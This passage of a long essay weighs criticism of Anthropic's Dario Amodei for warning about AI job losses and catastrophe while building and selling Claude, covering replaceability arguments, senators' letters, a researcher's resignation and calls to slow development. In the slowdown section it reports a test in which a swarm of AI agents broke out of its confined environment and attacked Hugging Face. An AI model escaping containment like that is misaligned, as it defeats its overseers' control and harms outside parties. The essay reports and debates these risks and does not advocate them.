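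McBride misstates the forecast as the loss of at least half of all jobs, which makes the supposed indifference look much worse. He also asks why AI companies that expect such devastation are working with the government to block all regulation. That criticism doesn't fit Anthropic well, because Amodei says the company supported laws in California and New York in 2025 that require AI companies to be more open about safety, although those laws do little for displaced workers.

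Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made a similar argument on social media. He called Amodei a "doomer" who keeps working on AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly human abilities in all areas), according to The Decoder's *Meta AI chief scientist LeCun's latest comment reveals deep industry split*. LeCun concluded that Amodei was intellectually dishonest, morally corrupt or both. He added that Amodei may instead have a "huge superiority complex" and think only he is enlightened enough to have access to AI.

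David Sacks, a former technology adviser to President Trump, criticized Amodei more mildly in September 2026, saying it "doesn't make sense" to him that Amodei runs a frontier AI company if he thinks frontier AI will end humanity. Sacks said Amodei should explain how he will make the technology safe or "step aside", according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside’*.

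The charge that Amodei doesn't believe his own warning assumes that anyone who believed it would stop building AI. But people do things they believe are harmful for different reasons. Smokers who believe that smoking kills may be weak-willed or may not care, while doctors give chemotherapy, which they believe poisons the patient, because they think it will do less harm than the alternative. McBride's two explanations leave out the possibility that Amodei, like the doctor, thinks that building AI himself will do less harm than the alternative. LeCun does include it, since "superiority complex" is an unfriendly name for thinking that AI is safer in one's own hands.

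Amodei's decision to keep building is still some evidence about his beliefs. Someone certain that Claude would ruin millions of lives would probably be less willing to continue than someone who thought it possible and hoped to prevent it. But Amodei wrote in his January essay that he did not mean to convey "certainty or even likelihood". Asked about his critics in November 2025, he said his concerns were genuine and "we're calling it as best we can", according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. Continuing to build is compatible with that level of confidence.

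### Hypocrisy and hype

Critics who call Amodei a hypocrite for building AI usually assume he believes his warning. If he didn't, he would be building something he thinks is fairly harmless, which would not be hypocritical. Critics who accuse him of hype assume he overstates what AI will do. McBride treats the two accusations as alternatives and asks which is true, but others have made both.

In May 2026 LeCun said that people should not listen to chief executives about job losses because they have "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell", according to Capacity's *‘Don’t listen to CEOs’* (2026). But in his earlier post he had also called Amodei "deluded" about the dangers of current AI, which implies that Amodei is sincere.

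In the opinion column *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, Wilcox (2026) dismisses Anthropic's warnings as "sci-fi", but also calls the company's hypocrisy "staggering", partly because it builds and sells frontier models while warning of doom. But if the dangers are science fiction, Anthropic doesn't create them by building the models.

A critic can make the two charges consistent, but has to explain how. Amodei might be deceiving himself, since a man with billions of dollars at stake may come to believe whatever makes his product sound important. Or he might believe only part of what he says. He could privately expect unemployment to reach 7 percent while telling the public 20, and he would still be building something he thinks will do real harm. A critic might also use "hypocrisy" to mean pretence, and accuse him of professing fears he does not have. That accusation faults him for giving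 the warning and gives him no reason to stop building AI.

### The argument step by step

The best case against Amodei does not depend on guessing what is in his mind. It goes like this:

1. Amodei believes that his product may cost many people their jobs.
2. Anyone who believes this of a product should not build it without a strong justification.
3. Amodei builds it.
4. He does not have a strong justification.
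5. Therefore he should not build it.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them.

Amodei would probably accept the first premise. He told CBS News that, without intervention, it was "hard to imagine" AI having no significant impact on jobs. In June 2026 he saw a "decent possibility" of significant enduring job loss despite everyone's efforts. He was talking about AI in general, and Claude is only one product among several, but Anthropic has admitted in its framework to "contributing" to the problem. His uncertainty does not refute the premise, which is only that the product *may* eliminate jobs.

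The second premise is too demanding for most products. A spreadsheet does work that bookkeepers once did by hand, yet few people would think its makers needed a special justification. The ordinary benefits seem to be enough, because work gets cheaper and the people who lose their jobs usually find others.

But Amodei doubts that this will happen with AI. He wrote in June that AI may change the economy far faster than earlier technologies did and may replace human thinking more generally, so displacement could be larger and last longer. If he is right, the usual defence of labour-saving products does not apply to his. Because he makes this forecast himself, he has to offer a better defence than a chief executive who expected AI to be an ordinary technology, and who could rely on the usual one.

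Hardly anyone would deny the third premise, and it holds for at least part of Anthropic's business, though the company would say that the effect of its product depends on the customer. Amodei wrote that Anthropic does as much as it can to help customers earn more with their existing staff, instead of only cutting costs. But he had acknowledged in January that an AI company must also serve customers who want to cut costs if it wants to compete. Claude Code alone had annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion, according to Hvylya, and its creator, Boris Cherny, no longer writes any code himself.

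Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise, which Romero's "Then stop" assumes. Amodei's justification rests partly on the claim that others would build the technology anyway and partly on its benefits, such as cures for diseases. In a public exchange with the investor Gavin Baker in August 2026, he conceded that by far the most accurate criticism of AI companies was that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world" (The Indian Express, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei defends AI warnings*, 2026). The benefits may still come, but future cures are a weaker justification than existing ones, especially if the job losses come first.

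If all four premises are true, they show that Amodei is acting wrongly, not that he is being inconsistent. He would be inconsistent if he accepted the fourth premise, but he doesn't, because he thinks he has a strong justification. Comparing his warnings with Anthropic's sales figures cannot settle whether he is right.

### The senators' letters

In the months before the IPO, members of the US Senate wrote to Amodei accusing him of inconsistency. Bernie Moreno, a Republican from Ohio, wrote on 5 October 2026. *‘Panic-inducing’* (Stan, 2026) quotes him as saying he did not understand how Amodei could ask Americans to invest their savings while "warning those same Americans that your product could ultimately lead to their extinction". Moreno cited Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that AI goes "really, really badly" and warnings from Anthropic's current and former researchers.

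Moreno objected to "panic-inducing commentary" that fails to tell Americans how AI can defend them against the same threats, but he did not ask Amodei to stop building it. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, had already asked for a pause in an August letter to Amodei, Sam Altman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg: "stand by your words. Pause AI development."

Both senators see a mismatch between Amodei's words and his actions, but Moreno wants him to change the words and Sanders the actions. The mismatch alone doesn't show who is right, because that depends on how dangerous AI is. If the danger is real, Moreno's remedy would remove the warning and leave the danger in place. If it isn't, Sanders's remedy would have companies needlessly give up a valuable technology.

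In late October, Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, also pointed out that Anthropic was disclosing "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while preparing to sell shares. But she asked instead for more scrutiny of those risks before index funds and pension savers became shareholders, according to Common Dreams' *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Warren Warns*.

For investors, the answer to Moreno's question is that hiding the risks from them would be much worse. John Coffee, a securities-law expert at Columbia Law School, told Hindustan Times that Anthropic's disclosures, once regulators approve them, limit its liability for securities fraud if disaster strikes. This answer doesn't help people who buy no shares, who bear the same risk of extinction even though nobody has asked for their consent.

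Moreno's question would also make much less sense if it were about jobs, because shareholders might make a lot of money from a company whose product replaces office workers.

### Why losing jobs is different from extinction

If AI caused human extinction, the cause would be an accident, in which people lost control of a powerful model, or misuse, such as a biological attack, rather than anything customers pay Anthropic to do. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. The Nightly's *Anthropic researchers warn AI could ‘kill all humans’ within a decade* also quotes him as saying that the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Alignment means getting AI to do what people intend, so he fears a disaster caused by a product failing to work as intended.

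Claude can cause job losses even when it works exactly as Anthropic advertised. A law firm might subscribe to Claude Cowork, get accurate memos on its contracts, and hire two fewer graduates the following year.

This limits what Anthropic can gain from its reputation as the careful AI company. Safety work is a relevant reply to someone who fears extinction, but it does not help the two graduates. A model that follows instructions reliably and makes few mistakes is safer, but it is also a better substitute for a junior lawyer. Sacks told CBS News that if AI companies can't control the technology, they shouldn't build it. That advice may be relevant to extinction, but it does not address job losses, because a perfectly controlled model can still replace a worker.

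In his June essay, Amodei distinguishes AI's safety risks from job loss. He compares the safety risks to those of cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which can kill many people "if designed or operated poorly", but writes that job loss may be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

A carmaker can warn of crashes fairly comfortably because, like its drivers, it wants to avoid them. Crashes bring it lawsuits and bad publicity, and it can make its warning less necessary by fitting better brakes. Few people would call this carmaker inconsistent, and most would prefer it to one that kept quiet. The comparison works better for ordinary accidents than for extinction, because nobody would let a company sell a car with a 10 percent chance of killing everyone on Earth, including people who never rode in it.

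A company that makes labour-saving office machines and warns of layoffs has a harder problem than a carmaker that warns of crashes, because better engineering makes crashes less likely but makes layoffs more likely unless demand keeps up. Suppose a firm's ten clerks check 1,000 contracts a month between them, and the firm buys a machine that lets each clerk check twice as many. It can keep all ten clerks and check 2,000 contracts, or keep five and check 1,000. Anthropic's framework describes the same choice, between producing the same output with fewer people and producing more with the same number. The outcome depends largely on whether clients want another 1,000 contracts checked, and the manufacturer has little influence over that. If the manufacturer improves the machine so that each clerk can check four times the original number, the firm will need 4,000 contracts a month to keep all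 ten clerks busy.

The machine maker also has a different financial interest. Crashes cost a carmaker money, but the machine maker sells more when its customers want to cut their payroll. Its warning may be accurate and useful to the clerks, and it is a hypocrite only if it tells others not to sell such machines. But it cannot claim to prevent layoffs by improving its product, as a carmaker can with crashes. It would have to help in other ways, by paying for retraining, seeking out customers who plan to expand, or supporting taxes that provide for the clerks who lose their jobs.

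Even this comparison is slightly too favourable to Amodei. A clerk who loses her job to an ordinary machine can look for work the machine cannot do. If AI becomes a general substitute for human labour, as Amodei thinks it may, the next job she trains for could disappear too. Anthropic concedes in its framework that retraining and help finding work might then fail to restore full employment. Someone who believes this about his product needs a much better reason to build it than makers of office machines have usually needed.

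## Anthropic's reasons for building the technology

Anthropic gave reasons for building AI long before Amodei's job warning. The fullest early statement is Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), and Amodei returned to the subject in several essays in 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei recalls that he left biology for AI because he expected AI to become the most effective way to find treatments for disease. He soon came to think it was also dangerous, and asked himself whether he should work on it at all. He concluded that the size of the danger depends on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it.

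Together, these texts make roughly this case:

1. Powerful AI is coming whether or not Anthropic builds it.
2. How dangerous it is will depend on how its makers build it.
3. A company that cares about safety can improve how the whole industry builds AI, and can do so best from the frontier.
4. Staying at the frontier is expensive, so the company needs revenue.
5. If democracies stopped, authoritarian states would get there first.
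6. The benefits, above all in medicine, are too large to give up.

The fourth step is mostly implied, while the company or Amodei states the others outright.

### Whether AI is coming anyway

In his January essay, Amodei called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the method for building it is simple and needs little more than enough data and computing power. He wrote that if one company held back, others would build the technology "nearly as fast", and that authoritarian countries would carry on even if every company in the democracies held back. He saw no way of persuading those countries to stop.

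The point about a single company is hard to dispute in late 2026. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei says the leading American companies are usually no more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Google alone released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. If Anthropic had closed that autumn, most of its customers could have found a similar product quickly.

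Anthropic may still have influenced how the race got to this point. It is one of the companies now within a few months of each other, and its rivals have had to keep up with it since 2023.

The point about everyone stopping together is weaker. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because technologies follow money and regulation changes where the money is. Amodei has moved some way towards this view. In January he allowed only for "a slight moderation", in which democracies would deny China advanced chips and use the resulting lead to build more carefully. By September he was asking companies and governments to agree on a slower pace. If they can agree, AI's pace is not fixed, and the first premise is true only of companies acting alone.

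### What Anthropic can do from the frontier

*Core views* gives four reasons for doing safety research on the largest models. The most serious problems may appear only in AI that is nearly as capable as people. Some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers need to see how a method's results change as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of that will probably have to come from work on them. Anthropic adds that paying for access to another company's model isn't enough, because researchers need to look inside models and train them.

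This is a good argument for training frontier models, but a weaker one for selling them. Anthropic trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and at first used it for safety research. It began releasing Claude only once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. According to a post summarised in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, the company's leaders repeatedly gave early investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models. The post criticises Anthropic for later releasing models that it described as advancing the frontier, without clearly admitting that its policy had changed. *Core views* contains no promise to stay behind the frontier, though it says that Anthropic did not wish to speed up progress.

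In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that about 6 percent of the computing power it spent on research and development had recently gone to safety, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Claude «ηγείται» πλέον στο 26% των εργασιών έρευνας και ανάπτυξης*. The figure probably understates its safety effort, since training new models takes far more computing power than most safety experiments. It is still a small share for a company that gives safety research as a major reason for its existence.

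Anthropic also hopes to change how its rivals behave, a strategy that Amodei calls a "race to the top". For example, he says that when someone joins because of one of Anthropic's responsible practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

Outsiders can't easily check that story, but some public evidence supports it. When Amodei promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly pledged the same, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. Amodei says a White House accord on superintelligence has since recommended similar steps across the industry.

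Competition has also weakened Anthropic's own safety commitments. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that Anthropic is dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says that the third version of the company's safety policy abandons its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it cannot give enough assurance about the risks. Anthropic would have wanted its rivals to copy that sort of commitment.

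Anthropic's influence also depends on its relations with developers, policymakers and partners. In July, Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described these relations as strained and the company as the most isolated leader in AI. Anthropic was the only frontier company that declined to sign an open letter to Washington led by Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. A company trying to raise standards should expect some disagreements like this, but it can't set norms unless others follow them.

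Amodei concedes that a leading company does more to raise its rivals' standards but also "accelerates the field". He says the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in front. Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic draws other companies into a race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as well as a race towards better practices. He argues that this is a bad trade-off if even Anthropic's practices fall well short of what superintelligence would require.

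The disagreement is about whether Anthropic's safety work reduces risk more than the competition it adds increases it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an AI catastrophe would be 20 percent without Anthropic. If its safety work cuts that chance by a tenth and the added competition raises it by a tenth, the result is 19.8 percent (20 × 0.9 × 1.1), almost no change. If the competition instead raises it by a quarter, the result is 22.5 percent, and the world would have been safer without Anthropic. Nobody knows the real numbers. Andy Matuschak, a researcher who wrote notes on *Core views*, found it unpersuasive partly because it doesn't address the founders' and investors' incentives to accelerate, or why other companies would take notice of Anthropic's safety work.

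### Revenue, China and medicine

Anthropic needs a great deal of money to stay at the frontier. In 2023 it expected the computing power used to train the largest models to grow about a thousandfold in five years. Calvin's list of complaints includes deals for $500 billion of computing. Philanthropy could not plausibly pay for that, so the company needs customers, or investors who expect it to have customers.

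The need for revenue would justify selling any profitable product, even one that does more harm than good, because any such product helps keep Anthropic at the frontier. Someone who objects to Claude Cowork in particular will still want to know why Anthropic sells that product rather than others.

Amodei's argument about China starts from what an authoritarian government could do with powerful AI. His January essay describes swarms of armed drones, surveillance that finds dissidents before they organise, and propaganda tailored to each citizen. He thinks only comparably powerful AI could defend against such tools. He also fears that a country using AI to build better AI might gain a permanent lead.

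If Amodei is right, some democratic country needs powerful AI. Anthropic doesn't necessarily have to build it, since OpenAI and Google are American too, although another competitor may help the United States stay ahead. The argument supports automating office work even less directly. Selling contract review to law firms helps stop mass surveillance only by bringing in money, so this argument depends on the one about revenue.

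Amodei's most personal argument for building AI is medical. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. Stopping development would also do harm, because a delay of a few years could be fatal for patients who are ill now.

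The main weakness here, as Amodei admitted in August, is that AI companies have not yet delivered most of these benefits. It is also unclear how many of the cures society could have without the job losses. *Core views* mentions AlphaFold, which was already speeding up biology in 2023. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins and cannot do office work. If specialised systems like this could bring most of the cures, medicine would be a poor reason to build AI that can do general office work. Amodei expects the largest gains to come from general intelligence applied to every stage of research. If he is right, the cures and the job losses would come together, because a model that can plan experiments and write up the results can probably also reconcile accounts.

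### "If I don't, someone else will"

Anthropic's first premise is a version of an old defence, which the British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined in his 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. A scientist who takes a job developing weapons may argue that if he refuses, someone else will accept and the weapons will exist anyway. Glover thought that people who judge actions by their results must take this argument seriously, but must also count the side effects, such as the example the scientist sets.

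Two years earlier, Bernard Williams had described a similar case that is closer to Amodei's. George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, gets a job offer from a laboratory that develops them. If he declines, the job will go to a man who will pursue the work more zealously. If only results matter, George should probably accept, because he would do the work more slowly. Williams objected that this reasoning ignores George's integrity, because it treats him as no more responsible for what he does than for what the other man would do.

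The replaceability argument faces several standard objections:

- The replacement is rarely exact. If a new company enters a race, the others may hurry, so the technology arrives sooner than it would have done.
- Taking part can signal approval. In the online discussion *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried*, an early investor in Anthropic agreed that this was a reason against investing and wrote that it had given them pause.
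- People remain responsible for what they do. A hired killer cannot excuse a murder by pointing out that the client had another killer's telephone number.
- Everyone in a race can use the same excuse. Anthropic can say that OpenAI would build the technology anyway, and OpenAI can say the same of Anthropic, and each is right only because the other carries on.

Anthropic's defence is stronger than simply saying that someone else would build the technology anyway, because Amodei also says the company makes the world safer than it would otherwise be. But the two claims are hard to reconcile. A company with enough influence to make the whole industry more careful probably has enough to speed it up too. Anthropic can't fairly take credit for the added care while treating the added speed as something that would have happened anyway.

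### Whether the case covers jobs

Most of this case is about catastrophe. *Core views* also warned about employment in 2023, predicting that most or all knowledge work might become automatable in the "not-too-distant future" and that the disruption could itself be catastrophic. But the research it describes is mostly about getting AI to behave as its makers intend, with some work on measuring AI's effects on society.

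In the most optimistic of Anthropic's scenarios, existing safety methods are nearly good enough and AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by going out of control. Anthropic still lists harm from widespread automation among the main risks in that scenario, so workers such as clerks may lose their jobs even if its safety work succeeds easily.

The replaceability argument applies to jobs, and in one way it is stronger for jobs than for catastrophic risk. If OpenAI sells a similar agent, a law firm can hire fewer graduates whether or not Claude exists. But this shows only that Anthropic makes little difference to job losses. On catastrophic risk, Amodei claims that Anthropic improves on what would happen without it. To claim the same for jobs, he would need to show that firms using Claude displace fewer workers than firms using a rival's model.

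The timing also matters more for jobs because, as Amodei noted in January, people and labour markets adapt slowly. If competition from Anthropic lets a firm replace a bookkeeper in 2027 instead of 2028, she loses a year's pay and a year in which to retrain, even though the technology was coming anyway.

He also describes how frontier AI companies steadily shrink the part of a job that is left to people. When a machine does most of a job, workers usually keep the rest, which protects them, and they may do well if they can produce much more. But frontier companies routinely look for tasks their latest model does badly, collect examples and train the next model on them. Most weaknesses disappear within months, he writes.

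In another of Glover's examples, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a bowl of a hundred beans. Each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager would notice one missing bean, so each bandit can claim to have harmed nobody, but the villagers have no lunch. In the same way, each new model might automate one more of every clerk's small tasks. No single release, and perhaps no single company, would put anyone out of work, but together they could leave the clerks with nothing to do.

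Anthropic replies that it can influence how customers use the technology. The January essay says there "may be some room" to steer customers from cost savings towards innovation, and that this may buy time. Anthropic also designs Cowork so that people review its work and make the important decisions.

Both ideas are reasonable, but the evidence for them is thin. In January Amodei wrote only that Anthropic was "actively thinking about" how to steer customers, and he gave no example of a firm that had kept its staff as a result. A useful test would take similar firms, some with Anthropic's advice and some without, and compare their staffing before and after they adopted Claude. The usage data are not encouraging, since Anthropic found in September 2025 that most of its business customers were automating tasks.

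Anthropic's own research department shows how quickly people's roles can change. According to Reporter.gr, Claude led none of the company's research and development tasks in February 2026 but about 26 percent by September, completing complex work from a simple instruction while people supervised. Anthropic wants to do much more research, so it may still need all of those people, but an insurance office may not have many more claims to process and so may need fewer staff.

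Amodei regards all his proposed measures on jobs, including steering customers, as ways to gain time, because "in the end AI will be able to do everything". That leaves the benefits of AI as the best reason for building technology that displaces workers. Cures and cheaper services could well be worth a painful transition, but this defence is much more ordinary than the one about catastrophe, and it depends on whether the people who lose their jobs share in the gains.

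### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who worked on training new models, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". He had done this work for three years, mostly at OpenAI. His posts drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

Coxon thought that many people at OpenAI had not taken in the danger, but that people at Anthropic understood it well. NDTV's *AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End* quotes him as saying that they believe nobody else will act responsibly, "so they must do it themselves, despite the risk". This is close to Anthropic's official case, but Coxon presented it as a trap. He argued that a company should enter the AI race only if it is extraordinarily confident that there is no better course, and that nobody should launch that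 gamble from "a private company's Slack".

Coxon also asked researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions. An employee can argue, as a company can, that leaving would change little because another engineer would probably take the job. Coxon answers that people with scarce skills can refuse together or press for new rules, instead of accepting the race or leaving it to someone else.

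Coxon is more credible than most critics in one respect, because he left Anthropic before any of his shares vested, so he gave up money and had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. But he had been there for only four months, which limits what he could have seen. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but that he worried about what it would do as the pressure grew. His argument was about incentives, and he did not claim to have uncovered misconduct.

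Anthropic's Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger but said the company was trying its best. Another senior researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more worried, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. Their replies make it hard to dismiss Coxon as an outlier, but they also show that people can share his fears and still think Anthropic should carry on.

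### The call to slow down

Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that earlier calls for a pause had made little sense because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. Two things had changed his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because companies were using it to build better AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. And during a test at OpenAI, a swarm of AI agents had broken out of its confined environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm might be able to take over much of the internet.

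Amodei proposed three steps. First, all frontier companies would admit outside evaluators, as Anthropic now promised to do. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from governments where competition law stood in the way. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei stressed that he did not want companies to stop training models. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well.

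Altman agreed that the industry needed to slow down, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, thought the direction was correct but the details needed work. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, had signed a petition asking the US government to help slow the automation of AI development, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026).

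Alberto Romero recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the proposed slowdown and that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to hold back China's AI. These reactions support Amodei's January view that states would be hard to persuade, though the American government was now one of the obstacles.

Jensen Huang objected most bluntly. On 15 September he followed Amodei on stage at a conference in San Francisco and advised companies to "run as fast as you can", according to a Guardian report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Jeong (2026), in *AI 속도 조절" vs "기술로 해결"⋯아모데이·젠슨황 엇갈린 해법*, reports that Huang called safety a top priority but an engineering problem, and denied that companies have to trade it off against speed. In his view, a company that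 isn't sure a product is safe can simply wait to release it, and no new regulation is necessary.

Huang is right that delay makes nothing safer by itself. But holding back unsafe products would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during testing. Huang's company, Nvidia, also sells the chips that AI runs on, so a slowdown could cost it a lot of money. That financial interest doesn't prove him wrong, just as Anthropic's sales don't prove Amodei wrong. Huang also called the idea that AI will destroy jobs complete nonsense, according to Antena 3's *Război între Anthropic și Nvidia pe tema AI*.

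### Whether the call answers the critics

The call partly meets Coxon's demands, since he wanted AI companies to coordinate. He also thought a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, which Amodei still rejects. Karpf agrees that a commercial race is dangerous, but doesn't think the chief executive of the company winning it should decide how fast everyone develops AI.

At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic, acting on its own, had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. It would also wait 14 days after training each frontier model before using it for research on more capable ones. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

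In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the 14-day waiting period almost laughable. He had already compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and said Amodei was proposing to slow to 50 when the driver needs to stop. After reading the November essay, he changed the 50 to 85. He supposes, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of full self-improvement from the dangerous point. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add only 84 days.

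Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where companies are a few months apart. It is substantial by that measure, since a company with a three-month lead would lose about half that lead. But such small leads also limit what one company can do alone. Anthropic can slow down by weeks and hope that others follow, while critics like Häggström think safety requires a much longer slowdown.

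Nate Soares, co-author of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, wrote in a November 2026 essay that whoever builds AI under these conditions must do everything possible to change them. If Anthropic builds AI only because the race forces it to, as the company argues, it should want the race to end more than it wants to win.

By ordinary commercial standards, Anthropic has done a fair amount. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei cites the company's support for a California safety law and for limits on chip exports, its delay in releasing Mythos, and its clash with the Pentagon. Mowshowitz accepts that these choices cost the company a lot. Against them, Calvin lists a team designing Anthropic's own chips, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law. A company can do all of this and still believe it is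 reducing the danger, but it would be hard to say it is doing everything possible.

The call to slow down would help the people Amodei warned about in May 2025 the least. He mentions economic disruption among AI's risks, but both reasons that changed his mind concern losing control of AI. At the San Francisco conference, he said that AI in use today delivers only 5 to 10 percent of its potential value, so development and adoption could continue during a slowdown. An employer could therefore keep automating office work with the models it already has. Clerks would still benefit somewhat, because the tasks that today's models do badly would take longer to automate. But none of the three steps involves selling fewer office agents or selling them more slowly.

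## Anthropic's reasons for warning, and what it has done about job losses

Anthropic could have built Claude without saying much about unemployment. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that he had warned about displacement to give governments and businesses "the best chance to adapt and respond", not to be a "prophet of doom". He considers it his duty as the head of an AI company to be open about the risks, and he described the public's concern in response as "democratic accountability working as it should".

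Many people in the AI industry had come to think that AI needed "better marketing", an idea Amodei rejected completely. He thinks people worry because they correctly see that the risks are real, not because chief executives have sounded too gloomy.

The essay begins with Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree. Amodei argues that governments move at about the same speed. Congress can take several years to act, and in that time AI can go from an amusing toy to the equivalent of a country full of geniuses. So waiting for proof of mass unemployment before warning of it would mean warning too late.

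This is a sensible argument for speaking early, provided Amodei can see further ahead than his audience, people who hear the warning use the extra time, and the warning itself does little damage.

### What Amodei can see

Amodei writes that people in his position saw early on where AI was heading. AI seemed about as important as a new consumer app or cryptocurrency to anyone who looked only at what models could do at the time. He can reasonably claim to know more than most people about AI's abilities, since he sees Anthropic's models before the public does and has data on how customers use them.

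Whether a law firm hires fewer graduates depends on how good the models are, but also on how much legal work clients want, what the courts allow and how quickly lawyers change their habits. Running an AI company gives Amodei no special insight into the last three. Even on AI's abilities, Anthropic wrote in its June framework that it could not forecast with confidence "even a few years from now", while Amodei's job warning covers a period of up to five years.

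The public is also more aware of possible job losses than it was. In August 2026 the Pew Research Center found that 71 percent of American adults expected AI to mean fewer jobs over the next two years, according to *Anthropic commits 5% of shares to new public benefit fund* (Liu, 2026). Amodei's warnings may have contributed to that expectation, so the poll doesn't show that they were unnecessary in May 2025. But if most people already expect job losses, they won't learn much from another general warning.

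Workers would learn more if they were told which jobs are at risk and how soon, as Amodei proposed in his Axios interview. A bookkeeper choosing a retraining course needs that detail, which a warning about "half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" doesn't include.

### Whether people use the time

Amodei's own account of the past few years suggests that warnings have limited effect. He recalls that it was hard to convince most policymakers and companies that anything other than a hands-off approach made sense. He thinks the evidence became undeniable only in 2026, above all when Claude Mythos Preview showed that AI could threaten banks and infrastructure. In his account, a demonstration persuaded officials, and it concerned hacking rather than employment.

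He also credits "a remarkable public backlash" with making policymakers unusually open to new ideas. If so, his warnings may have worked indirectly, by alarming voters who then pressured governments. But in August The Indian Express reported that the Trump administration still had no tangible AI policy.

Some preparations need to start early. Anthropic's framework notes that many American states pay unemployment benefits through old computer systems, which were overwhelmed by claims during the pandemic and took months to implement emergency extensions. A state that repaired its system before a wave of layoffs would do much better than one that started afterwards, and the repairs would be useful even if Amodei were wrong.

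The early measure Anthropic favours most in its framework is less convincing. Anthropic wants the government to give every American an investment account, partly funded with shares in AI companies, and argues that the accounts must start before disruption is visible because savings take time to grow. But $1,000 growing at 6 percent a year is worth only about $1,340 after five years, the longest period given in the warning about job losses. Anthropic concedes that the accounts cannot make up for permanent job losses that come soon.

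Individuals can act faster than governments, and some have already changed careers. SmarterArticles' *Mass AI Job Losses Have Not Arrived* (2026) describes a Guardian report about Americans who left office careers because they expected AI to erode those careers. Vanessa Hsia, aged 30, left public relations after nearly a decade to study comparative literature. A software engineer who asked to be called Chris joined a big-city police department, although nobody had laid him off.

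Chris left programming in good time if AI takes over most of it, but otherwise he has given up ten years of experience. He acted partly out of fear, but he also complained that AI had taken much of the thinking and fun out of coding. Hsia mentioned burnout and said AI was already automating routine work such as emailing journalists, so both were reacting to AI in their own offices as well as to forecasts.

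### Whether a forecast of layoffs can cause them

Employers hear the warning too, and a forecast that junior jobs will disappear can cause some of those losses by discouraging hiring. Suppose a firm spends $40,000 training a graduate, who then earns it $15,000 a year more than she costs. The firm gets its money back in a little under three years, so a manager who believes that AI will be doing the graduate's job in two years won't hire her, even if that belief is wrong.

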